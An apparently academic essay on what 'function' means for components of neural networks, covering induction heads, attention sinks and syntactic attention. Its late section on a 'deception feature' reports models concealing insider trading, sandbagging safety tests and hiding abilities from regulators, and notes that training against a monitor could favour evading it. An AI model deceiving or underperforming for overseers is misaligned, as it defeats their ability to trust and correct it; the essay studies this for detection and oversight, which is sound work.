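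Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often divided an animal into traits, thought of a use for each one, and assumed that selection had produced the trait for that use. If an explanation failed, they said, biologists looked for another use instead of asking whether selection had produced the trait at all. For example, a tyrannosaur may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground, but this wouldn't explain why they were tiny. They may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of its head and hind legs.

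Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what an organ is for has led to many of the advances in physiology. He was probably right, but his point supports using the question to find hypotheses, not to decide which ones to believe.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, has made a similar criticism of research on neural networks. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, begins with birds that raise cuckoo chicks. Considering how cuckoos evolved makes it clear that these birds are being tricked, but an old European belief held that they fed the chicks so eagerly because they felt honoured by their guest. Saphra thinks that researchers who look only at a finished network can just as easily mistake a pleasing story for an explanation.

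She describes several other reasons why a network might contain a component. The component could be a vestige, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never did anything useful. It could also be a stepping stone that the network needed before it could learn something else, as animals needed cells that detect light before they could evolve complex eyes. Components can also compete, so one may be weak only because another does the same job.

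Saphra thinks that some claims about a network don't require studying its training. She points out that even ancient people could see that eyes see and hearts pump blood. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, she says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. These roughly match our two questions, about a component's capacities and its presence.

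In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, make the same complaint about research on circuits and want explanations that predict something new. Their model is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found one more than four decades later. Darwin's guess about the tube made a prediction that could have failed, which guesses about finished networks often don't.

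### Ways out of the circle

Suppose we think that a component is there because it has a certain effect. Four kinds of evidence could count for or against this:

- **Order of appearance.** We can look at checkpoints to see whether the component and the effect appeared together. If the component formed long before it had the effect, something else must explain why it formed.
- **Changing the need.** We can train a network on data for which the effect wouldn't lower the loss. If the component forms anyway, the effect probably isn't why it forms.
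- **Blocking the component.** We can stop the component from forming during training. If the network learns just as well, it didn't need the component.
- **Supplying a functional equivalent.** We can build in another way of getting the effect. If the component then doesn't form, it probably forms in other networks because it has that effect.

Hempel saw functional equivalents as an obstacle to explaining why a part is there, but they are useful for testing such explanations when we can add one ourselves.

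Blocking a component during training gives better evidence of whether it is present because of its role than disabling it in a finished network does. Suppose one component is a vestige that adds 3 to some number, and a later component has come to subtract 3. The network would work equally well if both were removed. But if we disable only the vestige, the answer is wrong by 3, and the vestige looks important. If we had blocked the vestige from the start, the later component would have had nothing to cancel, and the network would have worked just as well.

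Even so, blocking mostly shows what a component contributes. If we took away people's umbrellas, they would get wet, which shows that umbrellas keep people dry. A better test of whether people carry umbrellas *because* they keep off the rain is to see whether they carry them on dry days. Similarly, to find out why a component is there, we should change how useful its effect is, either by changing the need for it or by supplying an equivalent, and see what happens to the component.

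### Induction heads

The best-known evidence about order of appearance comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), who compared checkpoints of their models. They measured how much a model learns from context by how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. According to Barez and colleagues, this measure improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

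Something else could have caused both changes, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. In the altered models, each key also included some of the key from the position before it, so a single head could find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models learned from context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

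This is good evidence that forming induction heads makes a model better at using context, but it leaves open whether the heads form because copying lowers the loss.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads in small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, to particular training texts. For each text, they estimated how a head's score on a test of copying would have changed if that text had counted slightly more in training. They considered only changes to the head's own weights. They then retrained the models with the most influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the texts, left out or repeated.

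Leaving out the influential texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating randomly chosen texts made little difference. Many of the influential texts were very repetitive, such as web markup, mathematical typesetting code and a text that repeats the string "Aczg". Since "Aczg" isn't a word, copying is about the only way to predict it. This is what we would expect if induction heads form because copying lowers the loss.

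Because the researchers had picked the texts for their estimated influence on the heads, the delay mainly confirmed that their estimates worked. The stronger evidence is that these texts turned out to reward copying.

The influential texts also weren't necessary for the heads to exist. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or repeated those texts. The scores still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the training texts, presumably because ordinary text repeats itself often enough. Removing the need for the heads completely would require training on text without useful repetition. Stephanie Chan and colleagues did something similar with artificial sequences in 2022. Barez and colleagues report that those models learned from context only if items of the same kind came in bursts and many kinds were rare. When the items were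 spread out evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead.

Jianhui Chen and colleagues found that their changes to the data affected both induction heads and learning from context, and they call this direct causal evidence that the two are linked. That claim seems too strong, because repetitive text might improve each separately. Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture is better evidence of the link.

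### A head that changed jobs

A strategy that is useful early in training may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied small transformers with two layers of attention heads. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another drawing of one of them, which the model had to label. Because every character kept the same label throughout training, a model could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it.

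The researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence to test whether a model was copying, which would give the new label, or remembering, which would give the old one. Early in training, the models copied. They later used a mixed strategy, choosing between the two labels in the sequence based on what they remembered.

The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this shift. When the researchers replaced the second layer of models from earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the models still switched from copying to the mixed strategy at the same point in training as before. The change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token now attended to their own position.

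The second-layer heads first reduced the loss as part of the copying strategy. A researcher who saw only the finished model might say that they formed because they serve the mixed strategy, which would be at best partly right. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effects account, their function has changed, unless we describe it as bringing a label from the sequence to the output, which they did all along.

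Singh and colleagues also asked why the models learned to copy at all, given that they later stopped. They trained models on sequences that only copying could solve, by giving the characters new labels every time. These models got stuck for a long time, but a model learned quickly if it started with the second layer of a model that had settled on the mixed strategy. Even a second layer from a model for which copying had never been useful could help, if it was taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. So copying appeared early partly because it was useful and partly because the models were already developing components that copying could also use.

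The researchers then made the copying persist. In the original task, the final drawing could differ from the matching one earlier in the sequence, which made matching harder. When they used the same drawing both times, the models kept copying, and so did a larger model with 12 layers.

This supports a functional explanation of why copying persists, because it lasted when it worked well enough and was replaced when it didn't. It also comes close to meeting Garson's requirement for selection, since the two strategies competed for the heads in the first layer. The main doubt is whether language models trained on ordinary text behave the same way. There is some sign that they do, as Barez and colleagues mention that some induction heads in language models later turn into heads that represent the task.

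### Attention to grammar

Researchers can also interfere with a component while a model is learning. A *masked language model* learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. To fill in "nests" in "builds ugly nests", it may rely on "builds" and "ugly", which are grammatically linked to the missing word. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in such links.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that this *syntactic attention* appeared abruptly, as the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Just afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

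The researchers then trained other models with an extra term in the loss, which either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, they got these results, averaged over three runs of each kind:

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on hidden words | Correct on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
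| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

On the grammar test, a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. Models in which the researchers blocked syntactic attention from the beginning never had the sudden improvement in grammar. This suggests that syntactic attention helps a model learn grammar, which is a contribution in Cummins's sense. It can't be merely a vestige that later components have learned to cancel, because these models never developed it.

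But the penalty may have done more than remove a specialised structure. The words most closely linked to a hidden word are often the most informative. Saphra gives the example of "football match", where the two words are grammatically linked but also often occur together. A model penalised for attending from one to the other would do worse even if grammar had nothing to do with it.

The experiment also provides less evidence about why syntactic attention is there. Training rewarded these models only for filling in hidden words, not for passing the grammar test. Syntactic attention appeared as the loss on hidden words fell, so training may well have produced it because it lowered that loss. Better grammar could then be a further consequence.

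Whether a model acquires syntactic attention depends on what it learned earlier as well as on how useful the attention would be for predicting hidden words. Models that were penalized for syntactic attention from the start of training found another way to reduce the loss at about step 6,000. If the researchers removed the penalty well after that, syntactic attention never appeared suddenly, as it usually does. If they removed it at step 3,000, the model ended up slightly better than one that was never penalized, though this advantage faded in longer runs.

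In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra recommends comparing many training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. If a structure and an ability vary together across runs, they are probably linked. Yet Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues found no such correlation between syntactic attention and ability. The ability could still depend on syntactic attention if a model needs only a certain amount of it and all the ordinary runs had enough. Similarly, we might find no connection between people's health and their vitamin C intake if nobody in the sample was short of it.

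### Attention to the first token

Many language models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token has little to do with what comes next. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. In *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (2025), Federico Barbero and colleagues reported that almost 80 per cent of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model went to the first token.

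The attention these heads give to a sink plausibly has a use. A step called *softmax* makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Attending to a token whose contribution is close to zero does little damage.

Barbero and colleagues think that sinks prevent *over-mixing*. Every layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers, the activations at different positions could become too similar to tell apart. Sinks would reduce the blending. They trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same, and found stronger sinks in the models trained on longer texts. If longer texts increase the risk of over-mixing, they also increase the need for sinks, so we would expect this result if sinks are present because they prevent over-mixing.

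In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't make the attention weights add up to one. Sinks then did not appear in models with up to a billion parameters. This fits the idea that heads use sinks to do nothing, because these heads could do nothing by making all their attention weights small. But we would also expect this result if sinks were a useless side effect of softmax, because removing softmax would remove its side effects too.

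*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Zihan Qiu and colleagues, describes a better test of this point. They kept softmax but added a gate after each head that could turn down the head's output, which gave the model another way to make a head do nothing. The share of attention on the first token fell from about 47 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the models performed slightly better. Since the models still used softmax, it is harder to regard the sink as a mere side effect of it. The sink seems to form because it lets a head contribute little, and seems not to form when the model has an easier way to do this.

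This doesn't show whether preventing over-mixing is the reason. A head that contributes nothing also mixes nothing, so the gate would replace the sink under either explanation. To choose between them, we could compare gated models that differ in depth and in the length of their training texts. If the reason is to prevent over-mixing, deeper models and those trained on longer texts should close their gates more often, even when their heads have equally useful things to copy.

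The experiment with gates also concerns why sinks form, not why they last. It supports an explanation like Cohen's, in which a sink forms if it would lower the loss. Adding gates halfway through training, once a model had sinks, and seeing whether the sinks faded would help test the claim that training *maintains* sinks because of what they do.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated things is functional. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it does better if features share neurons.

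In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Victor Lecomte and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce their input, with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Under a penalty that encouraged each feature to rely on few neurons, each feature tended to settle on a single one, and chance differences in the starting weights influenced which one. Some features ended up sharing a neuron even though other neurons were free.

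Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to do so. Training separates some of these pairs, but it can leave a pair together if one feature raises the neuron's activity and the other lowers it, because the direction of the change still distinguishes them.

In these networks, saving space does not explain why the two features share a neuron. On the selected-effects account, the sharing has no function, although the shared neuron may have one. On Cummins's account, the neuron contributes to the network's ability to represent each feature, and it doesn't matter how the features came to share it.

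Lecomte and colleagues don't claim that all sharing of neurons between features is accidental. A large language model probably does have more features than neurons, so sharing could be both useful and partly accidental there. In a small network with enough neurons for every feature, doubling the neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 should roughly halve the sharing if it is accidental, whereas there should be almost no sharing at either size if features share only for lack of space.

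Neurons that respond to only one thing have also misled researchers. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and these seem useful for classification. But Saphra told Quanta Magazine that when researchers prevented such neurons from developing, the networks performed better. Biderman and colleagues describe the neurons as vestiges, citing a 2023 study by Omkar Ranadive and colleagues. The improvement alone wouldn't show this, because a side effect that was never useful could also hurt performance. Vestiges must once have been useful, so evidence from early in training matters.

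### Following features through training

Features are harder to follow through training than attention heads, because the direction that represents a concept can change as the network learns. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by using a *crosscoder*, a separate, simpler network that takes the activations of many checkpoints on the same text and describes them with one shared list of features. Each feature has its own direction vector at every checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and is close to zero if the feature is absent.

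They applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. As a check, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors where the crosscoder gave the feature a longer direction, with an average correlation of −0.87.

Some features were present in the random starting weights, and most of these gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

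This order fits the idea that induction depends on information about previous tokens but doesn't establish it, because simpler features tend to appear earlier anyway. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to reach their peak later (a correlation of 0.31). To show dependence, somebody would have to block the earlier features and see whether the later ones still formed.

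A feature's persistence also doesn't show that it stayed useful. Weight decay can be too slow to remove a vestige, a feature that is no longer useful, in the roughly 14,000 steps between the later checkpoints in this study. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) partly addresses this problem by estimating how much each feature contributes to a task at each checkpoint, as well as whether it is present. A feature that stayed strong while its contribution fell to zero would be a good candidate for a vestige, at least for that task.

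Crosscoders also help with a bias that Barez and colleagues point out in research on training, which is that most of it is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for signs of it at earlier checkpoints. They can learn when it formed, but they are unlikely to notice competing mechanisms that disappeared. A crosscoder trained on many checkpoints can also pick up features that didn't last. Any claim that training kept one thing *rather than another* needs evidence about such features.

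Some of the features Ge and colleagues tracked replaced one another during training while the model went on doing the same job. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to the plural "teachers" rather than to "desk". One feature marked phrases like "near the desk", and two others marked where such phrases end, one more accurately than the other. Each of the three contributed most to getting the verb right at a different time in training. The need for the right verb may explain why the model always had some such feature, but we would need to know how the three differed to explain why it had a particular one.

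## What depends on the kind of function attributed

Researchers who call a component a "copying head" or a "deception feature" often only want to know how the trained network works. But they may also say that the component has made a mistake, that it represents something, that it will keep doing its job, or that a model would be safer without it. Whether these further claims are true can depend on what the researchers mean by "function".

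### When a copying head copies wrongly

An induction head can be involved in a wrong prediction in at least three ways:

- The head copies what came next last time, but the text continues differently, as with "Mrs Dursley".
- The text is unlike anything in training. For instance, in a long list of chemical names that share many fragments, the head attends to the wrong fragment and copies the wrong ending.
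- A storage fault changes some of the head's weights, and it now copies the wrong words even in ordinary English.

If training counts as selection, and it kept the head because copying lowered the loss, then on the selected-effects account the head is for copying what came next last time, whatever it does now. With "Mrs Dursley", it has done that, so the head hasn't failed even though the prediction is wrong. The damaged head is malfunctioning, like a heart in fibrillation. With the chemical names, the head fails to do what it is for, but nothing is wrong with it, just as nothing is wrong with eyes that can't see through thick fog.

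This verdict assumes that the head's function is to copy in general, but training rewarded it only for copying in the training text. If its function is to copy only in text of that sort, it has no function to perform in the list of chemical names, so it hasn't failed there. The head's history doesn't obviously favour either description.

On the dispositional account, the damaged head has lost the tendency that gave it a function, so it can't count as malfunctioning. Whether the head has its function when it processes chemical names depends on which text we treat as its natural habitat. If the habitat is ordinary text, the head still has its function and is merely operating in unsuitable conditions, but if the habitat is lists of chemical names, it never had that function.

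The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that, on the causal-role account, a part cannot malfunction if its roles are among its actual dispositions. A defender can still say that the usual analysis of how the model continues repeated text doesn't apply to the chemical names, and show where it fails. Some philosophers add that a part functions abnormally when it does something statistically unusual for its kind. But if a chemical company used the model only for lists of these names, copying the wrong ending would become usual and so would no longer count as a fault by this standard.

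An engineer may be able to fix the model without choosing between these accounts. She can compare the head's weights with a saved copy, restore them if they have changed, and otherwise train the model on more chemical names. She can also call the output a mistake because the user wanted the right name. But that standard comes from the user's purpose, and it doesn't imply that this head is at fault.

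### What an internal state represents

Many philosophers use malfunction to explain how a brain state can be wrong about the world. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The paper caused this state, so the theory implies that it represents "cats or crumpled paper" and that you haven't made a mistake.

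*Teleosemantic* theories avoid this result by defining what a state represents partly by its function. Fred Dretske developed a version on which the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier states of this kind carried information about cats.
2. Selection or learning kept them for that reason, so such states have the function of indicating cats.
3. A state represents what it has the function of indicating.

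Therefore, this state represents a cat, even though paper caused it.

Step 2 relies on a history. We couldn't replace it with the state's present dispositions, because those include responding to crumpled paper.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether anything inside a model is really about the world, or whether people just interpret it that way. On their view, a state represents something only if it has both an informational link to that thing and a history that gives it a suitable function.

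On one view, a model can get its connection to the things its training text describes from the people who wrote that text. Most of us have never come across enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned about it from others, and on this view a model can learn about it the same way.

The function is harder to identify in a model trained to predict the next token. Training sets a standard of success, but that standard is matching the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. If a story continues "The moon is made of" with "cheese", a model that predicts "cheese" has succeeded.

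Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. The people ranking answers are usually told to favour truthful ones, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the resulting model has the function of producing true statements and misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. They suggest more tentatively that a model could acquire such a function from examples in a prompt, or from learning the rules of a board game to predict moves.

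Raters can favour only what they *believe* is true, and training responds only to the second model's score. For most training examples, the true answer was probably also the one that raters believed and that scored well, so it is unclear whether the model's function is to produce true answers, convincing answers or high-scoring ones.

Dretske raised the same problem in 1986 with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. The bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water that has enough of it to kill them. In that case, the magnets misrepresent the conditions if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found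 the low-oxygen sediment by following the field.

Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state could not represent a fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops when the creature dies, which still leaves a fixed list. A language model's list is complete when training ends if its weights never change afterward.

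If raters approved some false answers, and training strengthened whatever produced them, truth can't be the whole explanation of why training kept what it did. But Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters usually approved answers *because* they were true, so truth is still part of the explanation. This seems right, but approval is part of it too, and we need some further reason to call one of them the function.

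Other accounts of representation don't require a history. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks for more than information. A state of a system represents some feature if:

1. the state carries information about the feature,
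2. the system can use that information,
3. using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, and
4. the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers these as sufficient conditions, without claiming that all are necessary. They explain why a map of Toronto represents streets to someone walking there. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had, but the walker doesn't act on that. If she always held the map the wrong way round, she would reliably get lost, but it would still be a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore doesn't require a representation to lead to success.

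If an accident produced a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, either both networks would meet Yetman's conditions or neither would. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the accidental network would lack the required history. Yetman's approach also makes it easier to tell whether an internal state follows truth or raters' approval. Researchers could give a model claims that are true but that its raters would have rejected, and see which the state follows, even if no record of the training survived.

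Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar requirements into experiments. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts each word's part of speech from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information. The researchers could then disrupt the information. If the model got worse at judging grammar, that would show that it uses the information. To test whether the activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, the researchers could change the activations to mark the word as a noun and see whether the model now accepts the sentence.

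An error like this might come from a fault in the parts that produce the activations or from unusual inputs. Harding notes that some function-based theories wouldn't count the error as misrepresentation if the inputs alone caused it. On such a theory, a head that attends to the wrong chemical name may not be misrepresenting anything.

Harding lets researchers stipulate the task that determines whether a representation is correct. They therefore don't have to decide which stage of training sets the standard, which would be difficult because modern models go through several stages with different objectives. But whether a representation is correct then depends on which task the researchers choose, much as a part's function does on Cummins's account.

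### Predicting what a component will do next

When researchers measure what a component does, they learn how it behaves on the inputs they tested. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) mention a program that could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, which shows that perfect predictions don't require a model of the game. The table would be no use on a larger board. They observe that the important question in arguments about networks is often whether good performance could extend beyond the kind of inputs tested.

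Knowing why a component is present gives us some guidance about how it will behave on untested inputs. If training kept a head because it copies in ordinary prose, we can expect it to copy in other ordinary prose, but we have less reason to expect it to copy chemical names.

This knowledge is more useful when we want to predict the effects of further training. Suppose that a model's training text is 90 per cent computer code and 10 per cent fiction, and that *g* is the strength of a copying head. In code, copying helps, and the loss is (1 − *g*)²/2. In fiction, let copying mostly cause mistakes, so that the loss is *g*²/2. The average loss is

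0.9 × (1 − *g*)²/2 + 0.1 × *g*²/2

which is lowest at *g* = 0.9. Without weight decay, the head therefore settles at that strength. A researcher who tests it on repeated random tokens finds that it copies strongly.

Developers now continue training on text that is only 30 per cent code. The average loss is then lowest at *g* = 0.3, so gradient descent reduces the head to a third of its former strength. If the new text had still been 90 per cent code, the head would have stayed as it was. The test on random tokens gives the same result in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen. Someone who knows that the head persists because it helps with code, even though it does harm in fiction, can predict both outcomes.

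Ungrokking is a real example. Varma and colleagues predicted it from their explanation of why the rotation circuit persisted, which they could not have done just by testing the circuit on every sum.

Such predictions depend on why a component persists, which may not be why it formed. The second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues studied first served a copying strategy and later a mixed one. Someone who knew only their first role might have expected them to disappear when the model stopped copying. Even someone who correctly explains why a component persists may predict little change if further training is short.

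### The "deception feature"

Williams and colleagues discuss the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. It is controversial whether language models have intentions. A model can also produce false statements without deceiving anyone, for instance when it writes a story or makes a mistake. But suppose researchers agree about which of a model's responses are deceptive, and find a direction in its activations that they call "the deception feature".

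They might mean only that the feature is *active during* deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported evidence of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, using simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When they set the threshold so that a probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in the test cases.

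A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, we might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether an equally simple classifier could get the answer from the input itself. For example, if a probe detects deception that is already evident from the words of a response, its success may reveal little about what the model has computed.

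For monitoring, it may be enough that the feature is active when the model deceives, as long as this remains true when people use the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought their probes were promising but not yet a robust defence. Their detection results give no reason to think that removing the direction would make the model honest, because a feature can be active during deception without causing it.

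"The deception feature" might instead mean that the feature *contributes to* deception. To support this, researchers would have to suppress the feature and show that the model deceives less without getting worse at everything else. Removing the feature might then help, though other components could compensate. Removal might also impair useful behavior, because a feature that tracks what a user believes could help a model correct a misunderstanding as well as exploit one.

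Establishing what a component contributes doesn't settle whether to remove it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware when it detects that regulators are testing the model. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and directs them to emergency care. Standard methods might label all three "deceptive", but Williams and colleagues would remove only the first. To justify treating the circuits differently, we need to consider who has a right to the information and who would be harmed, as well as what each circuit does.

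The label could also mean that training *kept the feature because* it helped the model deceive. That claim would require evidence about training. Suppose raters gave high scores to confident false answers that they couldn't check. If otherwise similar models lacked the feature when their raters could check the answers, that would suggest training had kept the feature because it misled people.

In that case, developers who deleted the feature and continued the same training would still be rewarding deception, and training might rebuild the feature or produce a functional equivalent. Changing how they scored the answers would be better. If they penalised the model whenever a monitor detected the feature, training would favour any change that avoided detection, including a different way of deceiving people.

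The feature might instead be there because predicting the text of novels requires keeping track of which characters are lying. In that case, better raters wouldn't remove the reason it is there, and deleting it could make the model worse at understanding fiction and perhaps at recognising fraud.

### One notion of function or several

Allen and Bekoff at first did not reconcile the selected-effects and causal-role notions of function, but later concluded that both are useful in biology. They prefer the selected-effects account for most of biologists' claims about functions. Both notions are useful for neural networks too. Someone who wants to edit a finished model needs to know what its features contribute, while someone who wants to change its training needs to know why those features are there. They don't have to agree on which of these is a feature's real function, as long as neither treats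 evidence for one claim as evidence for the other.

Allen and Bekoff also distinguish function from *design*. One function of a dog's paws is to scratch fleas, but the paws aren't designed for scratching unless selection has modified their structure to make them better at it. Similarly, a feature could form because it helps to predict fiction, and training could later keep it partly because it misleads raters. Better raters might then stop the model from using the feature this way without changing the feature much.

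Others may think that interpretability research needs only causal roles, and they could leave the question of why a component formed to another field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define interpretability research as producing "causal-mechanistic" explanations of networks, among other requirements. Their definition fits this view well, though they don't say that causal roles are the only functions worth studying.

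There is a good argument for this position. Once training is over, it can affect what a network does only through the weights it has left behind. Two networks with the same design and weights would respond identically to every input, and would change identically under further training with the same data and settings, even if one of them had come about by accident. So if a state represents different things in the two networks because their histories differ, as some function-based theories imply, the difference in what it represents can't explain any difference in what the networks do.

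The argument shows that a network's history isn't an extra cause of its behaviour alongside its weights. But nobody can work out everything a model will do by inspecting billions of weights, so the history can still be useful evidence. It can also help a developer decide how to train the next model, which has no weights to inspect yet.
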